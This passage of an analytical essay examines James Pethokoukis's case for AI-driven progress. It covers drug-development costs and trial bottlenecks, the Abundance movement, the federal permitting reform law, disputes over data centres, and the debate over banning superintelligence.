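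Rentosertib has a stronger claim, because Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. IntuitionLabs reports that in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, the amount of air they could forcibly breathe out rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but the trial split its patients into four small groups, and only 67 per cent of those on the highest dose completed treatment, against 88 per cent on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in Phase 3.

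### What ten approvals instead of six would save

Suppose a company spends $12 billion on 100 drug candidates. If six are approved, each new drug costs $2 billion. If ten are approved, the cost per drug falls by 40 per cent, to $1.2 billion.

Taking off Goldman's 25 to 30 per cent as well, which would reduce the cost to between $840 million and $900 million, would count the benefit of better candidate selection twice. Pethokoukis attributes Goldman's saving partly to better selection, which also raises the number of approvals from six to ten.

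The 40 per cent is probably too generous, because it is based on the company's total spending staying the same, and candidates that survive Phase 1 go on to more expensive trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate costs $10 million in Phase 1, $25 million in Phase 2 and $150 million in Phase 3, leaving out laboratory work and the cost of capital.

| | Historical rates | Better Phase 1 | Better Phase 2 |
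|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Enter Phase 2 | 48 | 80 | 48 |
| Enter Phase 3 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Approved | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of trials | $4.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Cost per approval | $817 million | $750 million | $670 million |

At the historical rates, more than three quarters of the money goes to the 94 candidates that fail. If the extra approvals come from better results in Phase 1, where the evidence for AI is strongest, the cost per approval falls by only 8 per cent, because the company runs more of the expensive later trials and the same proportion of them fail. If the extra approvals come from better results in Phase 2, the cost falls by 18 per cent. Spreading the earlier laboratory costs over more approvals would increase both savings.

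Shaywitz and his co-authors, including Scannell, reached a similar conclusion when they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Better results in human trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. Yet much AI work focuses on the search for molecules, where data are plentiful.

Improving every stage would save far more. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at each step of discovery would halve the cost of a project. The same cut in each of the three trial phases in the table would lower the cost per approval by nearly 40 per cent.

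### How long a saving lasts

As with research productivity in computer chips, a single saving only delays the trend. If costs double every nine years, a cut of share *c* offsets this many years of growth:

years = 9 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *c*))

A 25 per cent cut would offset 3.7 years of rising costs, and a 30 per cent cut would offset 4.6. After that, a new drug would cost as much as it did before AI, and the cost would keep rising. Over ten years, the old trend would raise costs to about 2.2 times their present level. With Goldman's saving, they would still reach 1.5 or 1.6 times that level. To hold costs level, AI would have to deliver a new cut of more than 7 per cent every year.

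Delaying the rise in costs by four or five years would still be valuable. At Deloitte's estimate of the average cost, a saving of 25 to 30 per cent would be $670 million to $800 million per drug. But Pethokoukis asks for a reversal. Shaywitz points out that a drug trial may take years to produce a result, unlike a test of a proof or a program. Companies will therefore learn slowly whether each new generation of AI picks better drugs.

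### Patients, permits and the pace of disease

AI has sped up early drug development. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that TD Cowen, another investment bank, surveyed 80 industry insiders and found that AI was cutting the cost and time of work before human trials by as much as 70 per cent. But Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the costly or failure-prone part of making a medicine.

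Blekhman makes a broader version of this objection in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He argues that institutions, people and living things set the pace of biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it succeeds at all. Ethics reviews and contracts between universities add months, and recruiting patients takes years. If reading and forming hypotheses make up only 5 per cent of a project, using AI to do them faster barely shortens the project.

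His best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that built a laboratory to go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman says only one of the six parts of its system involves AI. The company gained most of its speed by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

The point about grants matters more for universities than for large drug companies, which pay for their own trials. Recruitment is a problem for both. Roland reports that slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials helped lengthen development times in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, even as companies adopted AI. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in early drug tests after AlphaFold2, which also fits Blekhman's argument.

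Pethokoukis responds that AI can speed up the trials too. About half of Goldman's three years comes from the discovery phase, and he attributes much of the rest to faster patient recruitment and data analysis. Some early evidence supports this. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a Tufts University study of an AI agent from the company Medable in a cancer drug programme. Ken Getz, the director of the researchers' centre, said the agent sped up enrolment and reduced visits to trial sites. But the study covered one product in one programme, and the researchers used a model to estimate the financial gain.

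The investor Bijan Salehizadeh is more sceptical. He told Primack and Rychlewski in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that he expects AI to help mainly with statistics and paperwork. He doubts it will help much with the slow work of negotiating with hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

Faster recruitment also doesn't shorten the treatment itself. Insilico says it took rentosertib from choosing a target to Phase 1 in under 30 months, but the Phase 3 trial gives each patient 52 weeks of treatment, because lung disease takes time to get better or worse. Researchers could run shorter trials if they had an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a blood test that reliably predicts how a patient will fare, and if regulators accepted that sign as evidence. Shaywitz warns that proving the value of such a sign takes long experience with real patients, and that a company that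 pays for the proof also helps its competitors. Private firms will therefore do too little of this work, which makes it a good use of the public research money that Pethokoukis wants.

*Must AI cure cancer?* proposes no changes to how regulators test or approve drugs. The omission is surprising for a writer who blames regulation for so much else. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs both better biological data and regulatory reform to move faster. Blekhman wants universities and funding agencies to shorten ethics reviews and grant decisions. Pethokoukis supports reforming how agencies award grants, so he could accept much of Blekhman's proposal and still expect AI to make each trial more likely to succeed.

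## The alliance with the abundance movement and the dispute over AI

Reforms to research budgets, grants and permits need votes in Congress, and Pethokoukis thinks only a movement drawn from both left and right can supply those votes. He gained two prominent allies on the left in March 2025, when Ezra Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson published *Abundance*, in which they urge Democrats to stop defending rules that make homes, clean energy and new inventions scarce. Klein had argued with Pethokoukis on air the year before.

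### What *Abundance* proposes

Klein and Thompson argue that Americans have to "build and invent more of what we need". They want the government to choose its priorities, fund them and then stop obstructing its own work, as the political scientist Dave Karpf explains in *"Abundance" is a book for an alternate timeline*. They blame a shortage of homes for high housing costs, and the environmental procedures of the 1970s for slowing clean energy construction. They also criticise governments for attaching so many goals to each project that it costs more and takes longer.

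Two of the five chapters deal with science. One is about why discovery has slowed, a question Pethokoukis also asks. Klein and Thompson call the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, the main public funders of American science, irreplaceable. But they report many complaints from scientists about slow and cumbersome grants, and they propose that the agencies test different ways of funding research. In the other chapter, they argue that an invention achieves little until someone deploys it. Their main example is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

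Karpf likes most of the book but thinks it underrates the importance of funding. When grants are scarce, he argues, agencies choose safe projects, so the surest way to get breakthroughs is to spend far more and accept that many ideas will fail. He would raise taxes to pay for this. He also points out that by the time the book appeared, the Trump administration was dismantling the agencies its authors hoped to reform.

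Klein and Thompson's book opens in 2050, in a scene Hildreth (2026) recounts in *All Politics is Local*. People drink desalinated seawater and eat lab-grown beef, and drones deliver their medicines. AI has made workers so productive that most finish a week's work in a few days, for the same pay. Klein and Thompson explain that everyone gets a share of the profits because AI draws on what all of humanity has learned. Pethokoukis has long asked for cheerful pictures of the future like this one. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing group that monitors corporate influence on government, objects in *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) that the book leaves out how companies come to agree to share the money. It also collects interviews in which Klein said he wanted to repair a "dysfunctional" relationship between liberals and technology.

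### Pethokoukis's review

Pethokoukis reviewed *Abundance* for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, and welcomed Klein and Thompson as "pro-progress, up-wing allies". He wrote that without a movement that crosses party lines, there would be "no Age of AI and no Clean Energy Revolution". He accepted other reviewers' description of *Abundance* as the centre-left version of *The Conservative Futurist*. Both books blame reviews, lawsuits and procedures that mostly date from the 1970s, and he admits that neither offers a long list of policies. One example he repeats from *Abundance* is San Francisco, where a housing project waits 523 days for construction approval and another 605 for building permits, more than three years in all.

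Pethokoukis wants to go much further than the abundance movement. He called its programme cautious and technocratic, and asked for a lunar colony, twice as much national research spending and an end to NEPA. Companies fund most American research, so Congress could double the national total by itself only by multiplying federal research spending several times over. His market-driven programme might therefore need a larger government effort than theirs.

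Pethokoukis also disputes Klein and Thompson's account of the environmental laws as a sensible response to real problems that later outlived its usefulness. He replies that the drawbacks appeared almost at once, and that by 1981 the Congressional Budget Office had named the burst of regulation between 1969 and 1972 as a possible cause of the productivity slowdown. He thinks Ronald Reagan's deregulatory platform closely resembled theirs, yet they mention Reagan only to criticise cuts to solar research. The Reagan precedent supports his case less than he suggests, because NEPA survived Reagan's eight years in office and productivity growth did not return to its postwar rate until 1995.

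Pethokoukis would also have liked them to be tougher on trade unions. The book notes that Pennsylvania used union labour to reopen a collapsed section of the I-95 motorway in 12 days. It leaves out the New York subway, where a 2017 *New York Times* investigation found that compulsory overstaffing and very high overtime pay had helped push construction costs to billions of dollars per mile.

### Permits and power lines

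AI companies need land, permits and a lot of electricity for data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run their models. The abundance agenda in turn needs the cheaper energy, drugs and materials that AI might help scientists invent, because faster permits can't produce a technology that nobody has discovered.

The same environmental laws coincided with fast growth after 1995. In his introduction to Stapp's *It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress* (2026), Noah Smith argues that strict limits on building seemed to work while software and finance drove American growth and manufacturing moved to China. These laws could hold back an AI boom, partly because AI, although it is also software, needs power stations, which require permits.

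A coalition that wrote to congressional leaders in September 2025 put AI first among the causes of rising electricity demand. The letter, which Hochman (2025) published as *Letter of Support for Permitting Reform*, says that NEPA reviews of highways took 2.2 years on average in the 1970s, while a full environmental impact statement now takes almost four. The first figure covers only highways and the second covers projects of every kind, so they only roughly indicate how much reviews have slowed.

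The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate in November 2026 and then the House by 249 votes to 176, according to Focal News' *House Sends Sweeping Environmental Permitting Overhaul to Trump's Desk* (2026). President Trump signed it on 3 December. Between the Senate and House votes, Pethokoukis discussed the bill in his podcast episode *Build, baby, build* (2026) with James Coleman, a University of Minnesota law professor and AEI fellow.

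Coleman described NEPA as a "look-before-you-leap" law. Courts later decided that they could stop a project if a federal agency did its environmental review badly, even though the company building the project had done nothing wrong. Under the new act, a court tells the agency to improve its review, and the project goes ahead in the meantime. The act also exempts some actions from review, but Coleman considers the change of remedy the most important part.

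Lawsuits matter so much because delay is expensive even for a company that wins. Suppose a finished power line would be worth $100 million, and its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. A lawsuit that delays the line by three years cuts what it is worth to them today to about $75 million. Many investors who foresee such a lawsuit will put their money elsewhere, and the line never appears in counts of delayed projects.

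The drawback of this certainty is that a court may find a review inadequate after construction has already begun. Coleman says the act changes procedures and leaves substantive environmental protections alone. Treisman (2026), in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, reports that it weakens several environmental and historic-preservation laws. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a law with unchanged wording is weaker in practice if nobody can enforce it in time.

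Klein endorsed the bill in the *New York Times*. Although it could make data centres and gas-fired power stations easier to build, he accepted this because it would do the same for solar farms, wind farms and the power lines they need. Dean Baker agrees with most of the case for permitting reform, but says in *Ezra Klein Is Seriously Wrong* (2026) that he would have waited until 2029. He expects Trump to use the new powers for favoured projects, ignore the provisions that help clean energy and keep refusing permits for wind turbines. Coleman's account gives Baker some support, because developers of approved projects would have less to fear from the courts, but the government could still reject projects.

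The politics of the bill also complicate Pethokoukis's complaint about unions. Unions and the clean-energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Construction workers gain when companies build more, so unions can be good allies on permits even if their work rules raise the cost of projects such as the New York subway.

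Support for the bill survived an election that seemed to weaken the abundance movement. Democrats won the midterms in early November, and Reason's *Death of the abundance agenda?* (2026) concluded that they no longer needed to embrace growth to win. Some Democrats wanted to drop the deal and write a better one the following year, but Senator Martin Heinrich answered, "I'm not going to wait", as quoted in Trembath's *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit* (2026).

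Pethokoukis had asked for NEPA's repeal, but in an AEI post of 23 November, *A Positive Take on the Federal Permitting Bill* (2026), he welcomed the narrower reform. Coleman warned him that law is only part of the problem. A power line can need dozens of approvals, and an official who hasn't seen one for twenty years will be slow whatever the statute requires. Texas builds quickly in part because its officials get so much practice.

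### Data centres and the criticism from the left

Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project thinks the abundance movement is already much too close to the AI industry. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Gyauch-Lewis's early 2026 essay in The New Republic, lists the connections. The movement's 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing. Its featured speakers included Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, and its sponsors included a trade association that OpenAI, Google and Nvidia help fund. Inclusive Abundance, which coordinates the movement, made AI one of its five core policy areas and left out public transport. It also counts AEI, Pethokoukis's employer, as an abundance organisation.

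The essay also argues that companies are building data centres very quickly, even though Klein and Thompson think America has given too many people the power to block construction. Residents who oppose data centres rely on public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance writers want to restrict. According to the essay, Elon Musk's company xAI started running a data centre in Memphis without going through the permitting process and polluted an area that already had bad air. Data centres also compete with housing, the movement's first cause, because developers are bidding up land that could have been used for homes.

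Jerusalem Demsas, who runs the pro-abundance magazine *The Argument*, replied that data-centre developers have little trouble building and don't need a movement's help. She added that the bills the core abundance groups were working on had nothing to do with data centres, and that her critics could not believe anyone sincerely cared about dull housing rules. In *An Argument with The Argument*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) quotes her at length and answers that local opposition has blocked or delayed data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Gyauch-Lewis accepts that many housing campaigners are sincere and agrees with much of what they want.

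Demsas has a good point about housing, but her claim about legislation did not hold up well. The coalition letter had used AI's demand for power to argue for permitting reform long before she wrote, and by November Klein himself was saying that the new bill might help data centres. Gyauch-Lewis's argument has a problem too. If companies can build data centres so easily, local procedures aren't protecting residents very well, and if residents have stopped tens of billions of dollars' worth of them, developers do have trouble building.

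Pethokoukis can avoid the whole argument because he wants more homes and more data centres, but he still has to persuade the neighbours. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he writes that most opponents of a local data centre have ordinary reasons, such as its use of power, land and water. His guest Shuting Pomerleau, an energy analyst, called the opposition one of the biggest pieces of misinformation around in an interview that Pethokoukis reprinted in *FP! Week In Review #42*. Coleman thinks data centres should, if anything, lower other customers' electricity bills. They can do so by sharing the cost of the existing grid, but bills may rise if the utility has to build new plants for them. Voters in Georgia evidently feared such a rise, and in 2025 Democrats won two seats on the state's utility commission amid anger over prices.

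### Baptists and bootleggers

Pethokoukis also complains that *Abundance* doesn't explain why the left supported scarcity for so long. His own explanation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, which gave them a respectable public case. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported the laws because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

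In the review, the Baptists are environmentalists and health campaigners, and the bootleggers are established companies, homeowners who dislike new buildings and professionals who earn their living from regulation. Pethokoukis fears the same alliance over AI. Safety advocates acting in good faith would win new rules, and the largest technology companies would benefit because they can afford to comply. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

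This is a sound reason to look carefully at how a rule treats small companies, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Bootleggers would have profited from the Sunday laws whether or not drinking did any harm, and seat belt makers profit from a law that saves lives. The model also fits some AI rules better than others. Licences and compulsory tests might well protect the leading companies from new rivals, but a ban on the most powerful systems would hit those companies first, because they are closest to building them.

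The same reasoning can be used against Pethokoukis's own side. Gyauch-Lewis in effect describes sincere housing campaigners as the Baptists of deregulation, and AI companies that want data centres approved quickly as the bootleggers. Matthew Yglesias, a liberal columnist close to the abundance movement, distrusts such arguments in general. In *The billionaires funding degrowth* (Yglesias, 2026), he objects to assuming that people hold a view only because of who funds them, or that the funders act only out of self-interest. If the source of funding doesn't discredit the case for permitting reform, it can't discredit the case for AI safety either.

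### The call to ban superintelligence

The argument became urgent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a senior employee at Anthropic, resigned over fears that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The news spread widely because it followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace, as Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*.

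*A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that a company asking for its own industry to slow down is acting as a bootlegger. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what a dangerous technology might become in Google's hands, and they had no market position to defend then. Coxon gave up a job at a leading company, which is what most people expect of somebody who believes the work is dangerous. This evidence counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. It does not show that the fear is correct, and companies that began with sincere worries may still find some rules convenient.

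Yglesias asks sceptics to explain why they doubt the risk and to stop dismissing those who worry about it as eccentrics or victims of science fiction. His own aim, which people can share without wanting a permanent ban, is to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", a race to build AI that designs its own more capable successors.

On 21 September Pethokoukis turned his criticism on his allies in an AEI post, *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026). He wrote that people across the political spectrum have an "aversion to the risk and disruption" of an economy driven by technology and markets, and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable". Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar and other progressives were promoting a bill to impose such a ban. Wu reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence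 ban* (2026) that they wanted it to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates.

Pethokoukis is right that the resistance crosses party lines. In August he had answered Gregory Conti, a Princeton scholar who wants conservatives to oppose advanced AI, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*. But risk aversion poorly explains why some people are asking for restraint. Yglesias wants faster building in almost every other area, and Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. People who are averse to risk are also sometimes right about a danger.

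Pethokoukis made a more substantial argument in *Superintelligence soon* (2026), where he examined a scenario called AI 2040. He found its economics weak even if one accepts its assumptions about technology, which made him doubt the policies it recommends. That is a good reply to people who want emergency laws because they think the economy is about to be transformed, but a weaker one to Coxon, because a system could do great damage, for instance through hacking, without first producing an economic boom.

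Pethokoukis had also doubted that governments would slow AI down. His reasons in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) included competition with China, political polarisation and the technology's great promise. But by late July he thought fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

How much a ban would harm science depends on what it covers. Wu describes the target as AI that exceeds human capabilities. AlphaFold2 already predicts protein shapes better than any person, but it can do little else, and a carefully written law could exempt it, along with GNoME and many drug-design tools. Claude, which settled the invariant subspace problem, is a general model, and the automated AI laboratories that Tom Davidson described to Pethokoukis would need more capable general models. A ban on such systems would take away little of what AI has done so far for biology and materials research, but it might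 prevent the much faster growth that Davidson thinks possible.
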